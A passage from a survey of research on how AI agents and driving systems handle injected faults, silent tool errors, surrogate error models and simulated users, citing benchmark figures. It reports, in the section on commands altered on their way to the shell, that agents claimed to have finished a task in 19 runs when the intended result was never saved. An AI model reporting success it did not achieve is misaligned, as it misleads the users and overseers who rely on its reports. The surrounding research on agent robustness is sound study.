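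Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Noise*, injected failed and misleading replies during training. The model attempts each task many times, with this noise in some of the attempts. Once its success rate with noise comes within 5 percentage points of its rate without, the program makes the noise more severe and more frequent, up to half the attempts.

On the retail tasks of AgentNoiseBench, Qwen3-32B succeeded 43.2% of the time after training with noise, compared with 37.7% after training with the same algorithm without noise. On the clean versions of the tasks, the rates were 60.3% and 58.6%, so any benefit there is small. Several of the researchers had also worked on AgentNoiseBench, and the training noise has similar categories to the benchmark's, so the gains may be smaller for other kinds of faults.

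Too much noise in training removed most of the benefit. On noisy food-delivery tasks, the smaller Qwen3-8B succeeded in 11.8% of attempts before training, 16.0% after clean training and 21.5% after mixed training, but only 13.3% when every training attempt was noisy. ToolRL-DR, by contrast, worked well with altered examples alone, perhaps because its examples had a single step, while in a long task one bad reply can disrupt every later step.

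### The wording of an error message

Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, show that the text of an error message can matter more than the type of fault. Fault profiles usually treat every "rate limit" error as the same fault, and likewise every "expired login" error. Xu and Wu surveyed 3,001 error messages in 150 popular MCP servers and found that 949 of them contain instructions for what the caller should do next. Half of these instructions depend on something the server cannot detect, such as whether the caller can open a terminal or a web page, and many agents can do neither.

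For the experiment, they replayed recorded tasks up to a chosen call, made it fail, and continued from the same point with different messages. They tested GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and three GPT-6 models (Sol, Astra and Luna), all of which could act only through the tools provided. These are the average recovery rates:

| Message | Expired login | Rate limit |
|---|---|---|
| "Operation failed." | 61% | 59% |
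| The cause alone | 82% | 5% |
| The cause and the advice usual in real servers | 45% | 6% |
| The cause and the name of the tool to call | 84% | 88% |

The usual advice in error messages about an expired login was to run a terminal command. GPT-6 Astra, the largest GPT-6 model, recovered in 75% of cases when the message gave only the cause and in 6% when it added the command. It often asked the user to sign in, although it had a login tool. GPT-5.5's recovery rate fell less, from 76% to 58%. Xu and Wu think the newest models take written instructions more literally. When they used GPT-6 Luna to delete the advice before the agent read the message, average recovery rose from 45% to 82%.

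For a rate limit, the usual advice was "Wait before retrying," but the agents had no clock and mostly stopped. Advice that named the call to repeat raised recovery to 88%, but in this test the repeated call succeeds immediately. A real server might still refuse it, in which case stopping would have been right. When the agent caused the failure itself, such as by omitting a parameter, the wording changed recovery by no more than four points, presumably because the agent could see the mistake in its own call.

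Advice from the agent's own developer can have a similar effect. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) injected faults into GitLab, a platform for managing software projects. When an agent tried to finish with steps missing, it received either a list of the missing steps with recovery advice or a neutral message inviting it to take another turn. GPT-4o mini completed 57.4% of its runs with the advice and 65.7% with the neutral message. In all 20 cases where only the agent with the neutral message succeeded, the fault was a rate limit, and the advised agent made no further tool calls. The advice included an instruction to report the task as incomplete if a step remained blocked, which may be why the advised agent stopped.

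GPT-6.1 Sol, a much newer model, did worse with the advice in 17 of 215 paired runs and better in none. All 17 involved bursts of server errors. In later experiments with a revised policy, GPT-6.1 Sol and a Claude model completed every recoverable case they were observed in, even without advice. For current models, these faults may be too easy to reveal differences.

### Why scores from different fault mixes cannot be compared

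An agent that always repeats a failed call would do very well in some of these tests and badly in others:

| Test | Fault | Result of repeating the call |
|---|---|---|
| Iannillo and colleagues | Mined mix | Usually the same fault again |
| Zhou and colleagues | Error at the first call | Full credit, if the call is correct |
| Kaynar and colleagues | Timeout | Success half the time |
| Kaynar and colleagues | Permission denied | The same error again |
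| Xu and Wu | Rate limit | Immediate success |
| Sachin Gupta | Rate limit | Success after one or five seconds |

The framework may also retry a call before the model sees the error. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) mentions a plugin for Google's agent framework that retries a failed tool up to three times. If each retry of a transient fault succeeds half the time, only one such fault in eight reaches the model, while every permanent fault does. The plugin would therefore greatly improve the same model's score in a test with transient faults but not in a test with permanent ones.

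Mixes can differ just as much in the faults they contain. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) also aims to reflect production failures, but its mix is close to the opposite of MCP-Injector's: 30% timeouts, 25% server errors, 20% rate limits, 15% network errors and 10% faulty replies. Its purpose is to test recovery from transient errors.

Even a fixed fault rate does not put tasks on an equal footing. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) applies its rate to each step, so longer tasks are more likely to meet a fault. At 20% per step, a task with two steps meets at least one fault 36% of the time, and a task with ten steps 89% of the time:

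1 − 0.8² = 0.36 and 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

*ReliabilityBench* (Aayush Gupta, 2025) also sets a fault rate per call and tests Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o on scheduling, travel, support and shopping tasks. With Gemini, a simple agent that alternates between reasoning and acting recovered from 38 of 47 faults (81%), and one that also reflects on its failures recovered from 35 of 52. The difference could easily be chance. Nearly all the tool errors in the benchmark's network category can be fixed by a retry, so the 81% recovery rate cannot be compared with MCP-Injector's fall of 60%.

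The mix of injected faults can change which model scores higher. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) scores each family of faults separately. With altered tool interfaces, Qwen-Plus scores 0.931 and GPT-5.4-mini 0.856. With altered tool outputs, GPT-5.4-mini leads by 0.503 to 0.380. If 80% of the faults affect the interface and 20% the output, Qwen-Plus has the higher weighted average, 0.82 to 0.79. If the proportions are reversed, GPT-5.4-mini leads by 0.57 to 0.49.

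Separate scores are therefore more useful than a single total. An operator who knows how often each fault occurs in their own system can weight the scores accordingly:

expected score = Σ (share of fault i × score under fault i)

The shares have to come from the operator's own logs and include the calls without faults. The calculation also assumes that each injected fault lasts as long as the real one, occurs at a similar point in the task and has the same message. For a rate limit, changing only the message could raise the recovery rate from 6% to 88%.

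## Wrong tool results that carry no error message

An error message, even a badly worded one, shows the agent that a call has failed. But if a stock-price tool returns yesterday's price in the usual format, nothing in the reply indicates a problem. The agent can detect the mistake only by comparing the price with something else, such as an earlier result, a second source or its own knowledge. A test with timeouts does not measure this ability, because an agent can recognise a timeout without looking at any data.

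To handle a silent error, an agent has to notice it, change its plan and still complete the task. A single success score doesn't show which of these steps failed. If a tool returns a wrong price, one agent may never notice, while another may notice but be unable to find the right price. Both agents fail the task, but they need different fixes.

### A broken calculator

In an early experiment, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024, *Tools Fail*) gave five language models wrong calculator answers to 300 generated problems such as 9 × (20 + 7). The wrong answers had one digit replaced, digits added or removed, or the sign reversed. The models often copied them, and accuracy fell up to 47% below its best level without a calculator. A short warning that the tool could be wrong, with a request to verify its output, helped most models. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 46% to 81%.

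When Sun and colleagues asked the models only to accept or reject each answer, rejection depended much more on how many characters differed from the right answer than on the numerical size of the error. A tester who sets the size of injected errors as a percentage may therefore have little control over how noticeable they are.

The experiment also included natural errors from two components of a simulated household robot. The object detector made mistakes such as labeling a tomato as an apple, and the action planner sometimes proposed moves that would fail. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro saw the camera image and had to accept or reject the component's output. Their best F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 69% for the detector and 65% for the planner. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 had judged the calculator's answers correctly about 90% of the time or more. The two measures are not directly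 comparable, and the robot task required interpreting images, so this is only weak evidence that natural errors are harder to catch.

### Noticing, replanning and recovering

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured how agents respond to tool faults when, as in ordinary use, nobody asks them whether they accept the last result. Six models worked through 24 simulated tasks, such as booking travel or managing files, and a program injected at most one fault per trial. Timeouts, missing tools and renamed parameters came with an error message. In the silent condition, the program changed a number by 20% to 60%, dropped an item from a list or replaced a field, with no error message. Kraishan ran 1,920 trials and analysed 1,694, leaving out those in which the planned fault never occurred.

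Another language model classified whether the agent had treated the result as a problem, based on the call, the result and the agent's next message. Its input did not indicate whether there had been a fault. Its classifications matched a human's in 86% of 92 trials. Kraishan counted an agent as replanning if its next action differed from the failed one, and as recovering if the simulated environment ended in the same state as in a fault-free run by the same model.

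| Fault | Agent treated the result as a problem | Same end state as a fault-free run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Wrong value, no error message | 58.8% | 60.4% |

Agents noticed 91.3% of the faults with an error message, and the rate was almost the same for all three kinds, even though each requires a different response. Agents noticed 58.8% of the silent errors. The 95% interval for that rate is wide, from 46% to 71%, because there were only 24 tasks.

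#### The two baselines

The figure of 58.8% overstates how well agents detect wrong values. In 26.8% of the fault-free trials, the judge recorded a problem although the call had succeeded. Whether the agents raised false alarms or the judge misread them, the same would presumably happen in some trials with a wrong value. If it happened at the same rate, the wrong value itself prompted a reaction in only 44% of the remaining trials:

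(58.8 − 26.8) / (100 − 26.8) ≈ 0.44

For faults with an error message, the same calculation gives 88%. The correction is approximate, partly because Kraishan took the baseline from the middle of each run, while the wrong values typically arrived at the second step.

The recovery figures need a baseline too, because these models' words and actions vary partly at random. Two fault-free runs of the same task by the same model ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. The recovery rate after wrong values was 60.4%, and the difference between the two is within the range of chance. Without the baseline, that rate would suggest that wrong values spoiled about 40% of the runs. Only a missing tool clearly lowered recovery. Kraishan's explanation is that no retry can undo the loss of a tool, but this is hard to reconcile with the statement that calls after the fault behave normally.

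Wrong values probably do more harm than the recovery rate suggests. That rate is based on the state of the environment, not on what the agent tells the user. If a tool returns the wrong account balance and the agent passes it on, the trial can still count as a full recovery because the account itself is unchanged.

Agents that noticed a fault were at most modestly more likely to recover from it. Among trials with the same kind of fault, agents that noticed had 1.5 times the odds of recovering compared with those that didn't. When Kraishan also controlled for differences between models, the odds ratio fell to 1.29 and was no longer statistically significant.

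#### Reasoning models

Kraishan's six models were the reasoning and ordinary versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3. Over 450 matched pairs of trials covering all four kinds of fault, the reasoning versions noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than the ordinary versions but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. They recovered 2.4 points less often, which could easily be chance. The differences in noticing faults and changing the next action were largest for Qwen3, at 16.6 and 17.8 points.

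The way Kraishan measured noticing may explain part of this pattern. An agent that recognised the problem in its private reasoning, said nothing about it and called another tool would count as replanning without noticing. Reasoning versions have more opportunity to do that. All six models are old by late-2026 standards, so the comparison may not hold for current ones.

### Silent errors when another route exists

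*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studies recovery using ToolMaze, a benchmark of 400 tasks built from 270 simulated tools. Each task has a fault-free version and four faulty ones, with faults that are either explicit or silent and either transient or permanent. In three-quarters of the tasks, the agent can get around a faulty tool by using other tools. In the rest, the correct response to a permanent fault is to stop and report it.

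The silent errors include physically impossible values, results that contradict themselves or known facts, replies missing required fields, and replies about something else. An attentive reader could catch many of these without a second source. But with a prompt that warned of possible tool failures, the nine tested models recovered on average from only 28% of silent transient errors, compared with 81% of explicit ones. For permanent errors, the rates were 18% for silent and 38% for explicit. A retry fixes either kind of transient error, so the models probably recovered from fewer silent ones mostly because they didn't notice them.

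The warning helped some models far more than others. The table shows task success under the standard prompt and then with the warning:

| Model | No fault | Explicit transient fault | Silent transient error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% | 49.0% → 75.5% | 5.8% → 27.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3% | 59.8% → 65.3% | 6.8% → 43.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 75.8% | 60.0% → 66.3% | 8.0% → 14.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.5% | 36.5% → 44.3% | 9.5% → 9.3% |

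Kraishan had also tried prompting the two Claude Haiku versions to check briefly whether each result was what they expected. Their detection of wrong values barely changed, from 60.6% to 59.6%. ToolMaze's more specific prompt told agents to check that fields were present, values reasonable and types correct, and allowed them to stop if no tool could do the job. ToolMaze's errors are also more obvious than a number that is 20% too high, so general checking is more likely to expose them.

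Larger models were not much better at recovering from faults. Among six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with 17.9 points more success on fault-free tasks but only 4.9 points more recovery from faults. The models came from several developers and differed in much more than size, so size alone may not explain the trend.

### Checking a result against its source

Some wrong results look reasonable, so the agent has to go back to the data. Tao and Yin (2026) tested this in *When Tools Silently Lie* with ToxicBench, a set of small data-analysis tasks. In one task, the user asks which store had the highest revenue. The tool correctly finds Store B, with $450,000, but a program between the tool and the agent changes the label to Store A. The amount is right, so checking whether it is plausible does not reveal the error. The agent can still open the original table, which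 is correct.

A GPT model tested in three agent frameworks succeeded on 92% to 99% of 118 tasks when tool results were correct, and on 59% to 67% when the tests used altered results. This drop understates the effect of receiving an altered result, because in 14% to 26% of the runs the agent never received one. On 34 numerical tasks in the LangGraph framework, GPT-5.4-mini accepted the wrong answer without questioning or checking it in 79% of the runs where it received one, compared with 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

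Tao and Yin also let Claude Haiku 4.5 attempt each task a second time from scratch and kept the second answer. Success with altered results rose from 89% to 100%. When the second attempt instead received the first answer and instructions to verify it, success was only 90%. The automatic scoring accounts for at least part of the gap between starting again and checking. On a subset of 20 tasks, human annotators raised the score for verification from 80% to 100%, level with the fresh attempt.

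The fresh attempt did so well because the program altered only the first suitable result, which left correct data for later calls. In a further experiment, the program could also alter later results. Agents checked the wrong answer and still adopted it in 101 of 1,572 runs. In 78 of those runs, every check also returned altered data, so those 78 are poor evidence that the agents were careless. In a controlled test on three public tables, 48 of 48 fresh attempts and 47 of 48 reviews reached the right answer when the second stage had correct data, and none did when the data was fully altered.

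### Missing information

A tool result can also mislead by omitting evidence. *ToolRobustBench* tests this along with rearranged fields, wrong values and misleading alternatives. Seven models averaged 97.9% success on unaltered tasks and 45.5% when tool output was altered. Missing evidence was by far the hardest alteration, with 14.2% success, compared with an average of about 61% for wrong values and misleading alternatives.

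Some of these failures were unavoidable. A human annotator examined 60 results with missing evidence and judged that at least part of the correct answer was recoverable in all 20 mild cases, 14 of the 20 medium ones and 7 of the 20 severe ones. The benchmark counts only the original answer as a success, so an agent that reported the result as incomplete would fail, even though that would be the best response in many severe cases. The mild cases are better evidence of a weakness in the models. The annotator could recover something from all 20 examined, but in more than half of the mild cases all seven models failed.

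### Silent errors in real tools

Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, looked for naturally occurring silent errors in ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific tools for AI agents. They compared what each database offers on its website with what reaches an agent through the database's programming interface (API) and through the wrapper, a small program that connects the agent to the API. They confirmed 91 silent failures in 198 test cases involving 15 biological resources. They built the test cases around suspected problems, so these figures don't give an error rate.

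Of the 91 failures, 52 arose in the APIs and 25 in the wrappers. The most common problem was missing data or fields (38 instances), followed by problems with search, filtering and ranking (20). Only six involved mismatched, incorrect or ambiguous data. For ClinVar, an archive of genetic variants, the wrapper omits the field that shows which submissions count towards a variant's overall classification. The search function of ChIP-Atlas, a database of gene regulation, returns similar names instead of exact matches and can confuse a protein with a chemically modified form of it. In another case, the data were correct but the agent mistook a statistical significance score for a general confidence score.

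#### Commands that change on the way

A silent error can also arise before the tool runs. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, examined 47,828 shell commands that the coding agents Claude Code and Codex issued on Windows for six developers at one company. A command passes through several programs before it executes, and each can change it. For example, console.log("test") can lose its quotation marks and arrive as console.log(test). To find such changes safely, Yang and colleagues resent the recorded commands along the same path to a program that reported the text it received instead of executing it.

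They identified 11,982 commands as exposed to such changes because they contained long text, paired backslashes, quotation marks or similar features. Of these, 1,199 (10.0%, or 2.5% of all commands) arrived as a different command. One frequent change merged two backslashes into one. Of the 663 commands that ran with this change, 535 (80.7%) did the wrong thing without reporting an error.

The 10.0% may not be typical. In Windows sessions from two outside developers, only 7 of 657 exposed commands changed, though all seven did so silently. On Linux, more than 160,000 commands arrived intact when the agent software passed them to the shell as a single argument.

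To see how agents cope, Yang and colleagues had 13 language models save a change to a code repository with a message containing quotation marks. Every model wrote a correct command, but it was altered on its way to the shell, and only 1 of 39 runs saved the intended message. In 19 runs, the agent nevertheless reported finishing the task.

### Natural patterns that the tests leave out

Most injected silent errors are wrong values. Kraishan shifted numbers, and MCP-Injector's most common silent fault replaces about a third of the words in a reply, which often produces text that reads oddly. A list that stops after 1,000 of 10,000 records reads perfectly well. The tests do cover some of the natural patterns:

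| Natural pattern | Tests that include something similar |
|---|---|
| Missing fields or records | *ToolRobustBench*; to a lesser extent Kraishan and Zhu and colleagues |
| A search or filter that returns the wrong set | Tao and Yin, with calculations that ignore a filter |
| Correct data with a misleading description | Tao and Yin, with outdated or swapped column descriptions |
| A different action from the one the agent requested | Only the experiments by Yang and colleagues |

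Changing a tool's reply cannot reproduce the effects of an altered command. In Kraishan's test, the agent receives a wrong value, but the environment is exactly as a successful call would have left it. An altered command can write the wrong text to a file, and the reply then accurately describes an action that the agent never intended. Checking that reply for plausibility may reveal nothing, so the agent would have to inspect the file.

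The tests also tend to make silent errors too easy to recover from. Kraishan's errors and those in Tao and Yin's main test occurred once per trial, so a second call could return the correct value. But in ToolUniverse, the ClinVar field is missing from every reply. Similarly, a command that loses a backslash will lose it again if the agent sends it the same way. Repeating the call in such cases gives the same wrong result, which might seem to confirm it. ToolMaze includes permanent silent errors, but most of its tasks offer another way to reach the answer.

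A more realistic test could take its errors from the audit, such as removing the same field from every reply or always returning the first 1,000 records without the total. It would also credit an agent for reporting that its data may be incomplete.

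## Testing whether an error model can stand in for the real component

A test can give a misleading result even when the injected error exactly copies a real one. A tester who removes the same field from every tool reply reproduces one known fault, but the real tool may have others, and this one may matter only in some tasks. The same problem arises with every surrogate, which is an easy-to-run model that a test uses in place of a real component. A surrogate's fidelity is how closely its errors and their effects on the downstream component match those of the component it replaces.

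### Five things that can match

Testers can compare a surrogate with the real component in five respects, which become progressively harder to check. In each row of this table, a surrogate for a pedestrian detector matches in one respect and misleads in another:

| What matches | How the surrogate can still mislead |
|---|---|
| Average error rate | It misses 5% of pedestrians at all hours, while the detector misses 1% by day and 9% at night. |
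| Error rate in each condition | It scatters the night-time misses over single frames, while the detector loses a pedestrian for two seconds at a time. |
| Patterns over time and between objects | It gives each pedestrian a steady identity, while the real tracker keeps changing it, so the planner can't predict where the pedestrian is going. |
| Behaviour of one downstream component | It leaves out phantoms, which this planner ignores but another would brake for. |
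| Ranking of several downstream components | It puts the planners in the right order but halves all their crash rates. |

A surrogate can rank two planners correctly even if its crash rates are wrong, so it can be good enough for choosing between them but useless for deciding whether either is safe. Checking the ranking takes many runs because several planners have to run with the real component as well as the surrogate. If one planner fails in 2% of runs and another in 3%, an 80% chance of detecting the difference requires about 3,800 runs of each.

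Piazzoni and colleagues consider an error model valid if and only if the vehicle behaves comparably when using the model and when using its actual sensors and perception software. They say that properly checking a model fitted to real recordings requires physical tests, which would also have to validate the simulator's vehicle dynamics. They suggest a simpler check, which they consider less effective, of whether the generated errors match the real ones in size and distribution.

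Comparing errors is easier because it needs only recordings, with no driving, and the same recordings work for any planner. In principle it could even be sufficient, because no planner could behave differently with a surrogate that produced every possible error with exactly the right probability after every possible sequence of events. In practice, testers compare a few summaries, such as the miss rate and the spread of position errors, and the planner may react to something the summaries leave out. The planner check on EMPERROR measured behaviour, but only as total collision rates in an open-loop test.

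### A closed-loop comparison with two lidar detectors

Sadeghi and colleagues at Five AI made a more direct comparison in 2021, in *A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation*. They ran a self-driving car in CARLA with a real lidar detector processing simulated laser returns, then ran it again with a surrogate in place of the detector.

The surrogate is a small neural network that handles one object at a time. Its inputs are the object's position, orientation, speed, rate of turn and size, and how much of it is hidden. To calculate the hidden share, the simulator casts a small number of rays towards the object, which is much cheaper than simulating a full laser scan. The network returns a detection probability and a Gaussian distribution for the reported position. Training maximises

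Σ_i [log p(d_i | s_i) + d_i log p(x_i | s_i)]

where s_i describes object i, d_i is 1 if the real detector found it and 0 if not, and x_i is the position the detector reported. The second term disappears for missed objects, so the network learns position errors only from detections. Like most perception error models, this one cannot produce phantoms.

#### A parked car behind a moving one

In one task, the car follows a fast vehicle that suddenly changes lanes and reveals a parked car. The detector was PIXOR, followed by a filter that estimates speeds from successive positions. Besides the surrogate, the team tried a logistic regression that decides only which objects to miss, random noise in position and speed with no misses, and the true objects:

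| Input to the planner | Objects detected in the test recording | Hardest braking (1 = maximum) | Time of hardest braking | Average distance from the car's position with PIXOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIXOR | 48% | 1.00 | 13.5 s | – |
| Neural surrogate | 53% | 1.00 | 13.5 s | 0.4 m |
| Logistic regression | 24% | 0.52 | 15.8 s | 1.6 m |
| Random noise, no misses | 100% | 0.38 | 19.0 s | 4.9 m |
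| True objects | 100% | 0.09 | 19.9 s | 4.9 m |

With the true objects, the car slowed down gently. With PIXOR, it detected the parked car late and braked at full force, and the neural surrogate reproduced this closely. The random noise had position errors of about the right size, but it left the car as far from the path it took with PIXOR as using no errors at all. Missed detections mattered in this situation, so matching the position errors well did not help.

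The logistic regression missed many more objects than PIXOR did, yet the car braked only half as hard. Presumably many of the extra misses were objects that didn't affect the car. A tester comparing only average miss rates would have expected the car to brake harder with the logistic regression than with PIXOR.

#### A larger set of drives

The second comparison used the CARLA leaderboard, a public collection of town and motorway routes. This time the detector was CenterPoint, which the team had trained on simulated and real lidar data. The surrogate received each vehicle's make and model as an extra input. A simple planner followed a fixed route and braked to avoid collisions.

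| Result | CenterPoint | Surrogate | True objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions with vehicles | 60 | 63 | 23 |
| Collisions with pedestrians | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Median time between collisions | 41 s | 63 s | 471 s |
| Average share of the route completed | 81.9% | 93.9% | 91.4% |

The surrogate is a much better substitute for the detector than the true objects are. A test on true objects would have missed more than half of the collisions.

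The near-perfect match in collision counts is partly luck. The counts are so small that, if collisions are independent, the data are compatible with the surrogate causing anywhere from 26% fewer collisions than CenterPoint to 49% more. The car also got further along its routes with the surrogate. The surrogate caused roughly 8% fewer collisions relative to the share of the route completed, and the typical time between collisions was 50% longer.

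Route completion differed because CenterPoint sometimes misclassified street furniture as a road user, which disrupted the planner and kept the car from finishing the route. The surrogate produces no phantom detections, so this never happened in its drives. The results support using the surrogate to count collisions, but are evidence against using it to measure progress.

#### Speed, and what the comparison leaves open

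In the task with the parked car, a simulation step took 1.64 seconds with PIXOR and 0.087 seconds with the surrogate, a speed-up of about 19 times. Excluding sensor simulation time, the speed-up was almost 90 times. These measurements come from a laptop processor. The speed-up would be smaller on graphics processors, where detectors normally run and are much faster. However, a test with the surrogate doesn't need a graphics processor for perception.

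Sadeghi's team could make this comparison because both sides were simulated, as Piazzoni and colleagues point out. The sensor simulation and the vehicle's movements were identical in both sets of drives, so any difference in behaviour came from the surrogate. The result supports using the surrogate in place of CenterPoint in CARLA. It does not show how CenterPoint behaves behind a real windscreen in real rain, and a surrogate trained on simulated laser returns inherits every flaw in the simulation.

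The experiment also tested only one planner with each detector, so it cannot show whether the surrogate would rank planners correctly. A planner that typically collides every 41 seconds provides evidence about common failures, but the interesting failures of a planner good enough to drive on public roads are far rarer.

### Why estimates of rare failures are fragile

A surrogate can be almost perfect at every step and still give a worthless estimate of a rare failure. The reason is easiest to see with a measure called total variation distance. Let P(A | h) be the probability that the real component makes an error in some set A after the history h, and let Q(A | h) be the surrogate's probability of the same thing. The distance is the largest disagreement over all possible sets of errors:

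TV = max_A |P(A | h) − Q(A | h)|

Suppose this distance is at most ε at every step, whatever has happened before. Suppose also that two simulations have the same planner, traffic and other random events, but one uses the real component's errors and the other uses the surrogate's.

If two distributions are within ε of each other, it is possible to draw from both at once so that the two draws are identical with a probability of at least 1 − ε. At the first step, then, the errors differ with a probability of at most ε. If they are identical, the two cars do the same thing and their histories stay identical, so the same argument applies at the second step, and so on. The probability that the errors differ at any of T steps is therefore at most

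1 − (1 − ε)^T ≤ Tε

If they never differ, either both cars crash or neither does. The two crash probabilities can therefore differ by at most Tε:

|p_real − p_surrogate| ≤ Tε

With ε = 0.001 and 100 steps, the limit is 0.1. Even if a surrogate matches the detector to within a tenth of a percentage point at every step, testing with it could give an estimated crash probability of one in a million when the true probability is close to 10%.

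This worst case can happen. Suppose the detector places an oncoming car in the wrong lane in one frame out of 1,000, the planner swerves and crashes every time, and the surrogate never makes this error. Over 100 frames, the crash probability is then zero with the surrogate and 1 − 0.999^100, or 9.5%, with the real detector. If the two disagreed equally often but only about parked cars behind the vehicle, the crash probabilities would probably be equal. The bound is the same in both cases because it does not depend on how the planner responds to an error.

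Testers also can't easily make ε small enough. Estimating a risk of 10^−6 to within 10% would require ε = 10^−9 under the bound. Even confirming, at 95% confidence, that just one kind of error occurs in fewer than one frame in a billion would take three billion independent frames without that error. At ten frames a second, that is nine and a half years of recording.

Smaller, more ordinary mistakes in the surrogate also compound. If a crash requires 20 misses in a row, and the surrogate makes each miss 10% less likely than the real component does, it underestimates the crash probability by a factor of 1/0.9^20, or about eight. A surrogate with a miss rate of 9% instead of 10% would pass most comparisons of average errors.

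#### How much driving the recordings contain

nuScenes has 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, or 5.6 hours of driving. If a type of error never appears in n independent observations, its true frequency could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. An error that never occurs in 5.6 hours could therefore occur on the road as often as once every 1.9 hours. To show that it occurs less than once in 10,000 hours, a car would have to drive 30,000 hours without it.

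The number of labelled frames can make a dataset look more informative than it is. nuScenes has about 40,000 labelled frames, two per second, and an error absent from 40,000 independent frames has a frequency below 0.0075%. But frames from the same 20-second scene mostly show the same road users in the same light. If an error depends on a condition of the scene, such as a low sun directly ahead, the dataset provides only 1,000 observations, one per scene, and the limit is 0.3% of scenes, 40 times as high. If only 100 of the scenes were in rain, an error absent from all of them could still occur in 3% of rainy scenes.

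Running a million simulations with the surrogate reduces the sampling error in the crash probability estimated with it, but leaves the difference between the surrogate and the detector unchanged.

### Simulated tools and users

Agents have the same problem, because a test often replaces their tools, and even the people they serve, with programs. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, borrow a definition from robotics. If ψ_s is an agent's score in simulation and ψ_r its score on the same measure in reality, the gap is

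G = ψ_s − ψ_r

The causes of a gap between simulated and real results can be divided into four groups: what the agent observes, what its actions do, how the environment changes in response, and how the test scores the result. A small gap does not prove that the simulation is faithful, because the effects of these causes can cancel out. If simulated users are too helpful and simulated tools reject valid requests, an agent's score may match its real score even though both simulations are wrong.

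#### Replies from a copied tool

Many tools are hard to test because they are tied to private accounts. In *MCP-Persona*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) therefore built copies of such tools, including those of Lark, a workplace app for messages and calendars. They sent the real tools valid and deliberately faulty calls, recorded the replies, and had a language model write a program that behaves the same way.

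The copies were tested on 50 recorded calls to Lark's 14 tools, half of which had succeeded and half of which had failed. Before each call was sent to the copy, the data were restored to their state before the original call. The copy matched the real tool on success or failure in 47 cases (94%). A copy that a language model had written from the documentation alone matched in only 29 (58%). It rejected 13 of the 25 valid calls and accepted 8 of the 25 faulty ones, which suggests that documentation is a poor basis for simulating how a tool fails.

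With 50 calls, the true agreement could be from about 84% to 98%. Even at 94%, if each call has an independent 6% chance of a wrong outcome, 46% of ten-call tasks would contain at least one. The check also compared replies one at a time, without running an agent on the real and the copied tools, so it corresponds to comparing error rates rather than downstream behaviour. Restoring the data before every call makes the comparison fair but prevents mistakes from building up over a session.

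#### Correct replies and wrong records

Accumulating mistakes are a particular danger when a language model simulates a tool directly instead of writing a program to do it. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 400 cases from 167 environments. Each model received the current data of a simulated system, a tool call and the tool's source code, and had to predict the reply and every change to the data.

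The predicted data were correct in at least 99% of cases when the call changed nothing, but in only 10% to 23% when it changed something. With one change, accuracy ranged from 36% to 72% across the models, and with five changes no model exceeded 4%.

The replies were often right even when the data were wrong. For four of the models, the reply exactly matched the real one in 50% to 64% of the failures with three or more changes. A simulated booking tool could therefore confirm a reservation correctly but record it on the wrong date. The agent would have no reason to suspect an error until a later search returned the wrong record, and the tester might then blame the agent. In a fault-injection test, such mistakes would add silent errors that nobody had planned or logged.

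The figures somewhat exaggerate the practical problem. A prediction counted as wrong if any detail differed, even the exact time of the call, which a model cannot know without running the code. The models also answered without extended reasoning, and stronger ones have since appeared. A simple way to avoid the weakness is to let an ordinary program keep the records, as the copies in *MCP-Persona* do.

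#### Users who are too easy to help

The user is an upstream component too, because the agent acts on what the user writes. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun et al., 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users on 165 airline and online shopping customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The same GPT-5.2-based agent served them all.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose language models that simulated users, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable ones. The simulated users tended to give all the details at once and to stay polite when the agent made mistakes. For instance, only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's. In such a test, being bad at asking for missing information would barely lower an agent's score.

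Four models trained specifically to imitate people or play characters erred in the other direction, and the agent did worse with them than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty following the task instructions rather than to more realistic behaviour.

The study also shows that tests of fidelity can disagree. Zhou and colleagues scored each simulated user on how closely its style resembled people's and, separately, on how closely the agent's success rate with it matched the rate with people on tasks of similar difficulty. Of the twelve general-purpose models in their main comparison, GPT-4o had the second-lowest style score (31.5 out of 100) but the best match in success rates, with an average difference of 9.6 percentage points, compared with 8.1 points between different groups of people. A simulated user's style is therefore a poor guide to whether it makes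 the task as hard as a person would.

When the team rewrote one simulator's instructions to make it more human-like, some of its habits became more like people's, but the average difference in success rates grew from 18 to 29 points on 50 tasks. The trial was small, but it suggests that correcting one visible flaw at a time may not improve the test.

The human conversations were not entirely natural either, because the participants were paid volunteers playing customers. Real customers may be less patient. The main results also come from one agent, so they don't show whether simulated users rank agents correctly. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users to compare agents broadly, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks and reporting whether the ranking stays the same.

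τ-bench's scoring also disagreed with participants' judgments. The benchmark counts a task as a success if the database ends up in the expected state, but participants considered 70.6% of the officially failed conversations successful. Even a perfect simulated user would not resolve this disagreement.

### What software engineers learned about artificial faults

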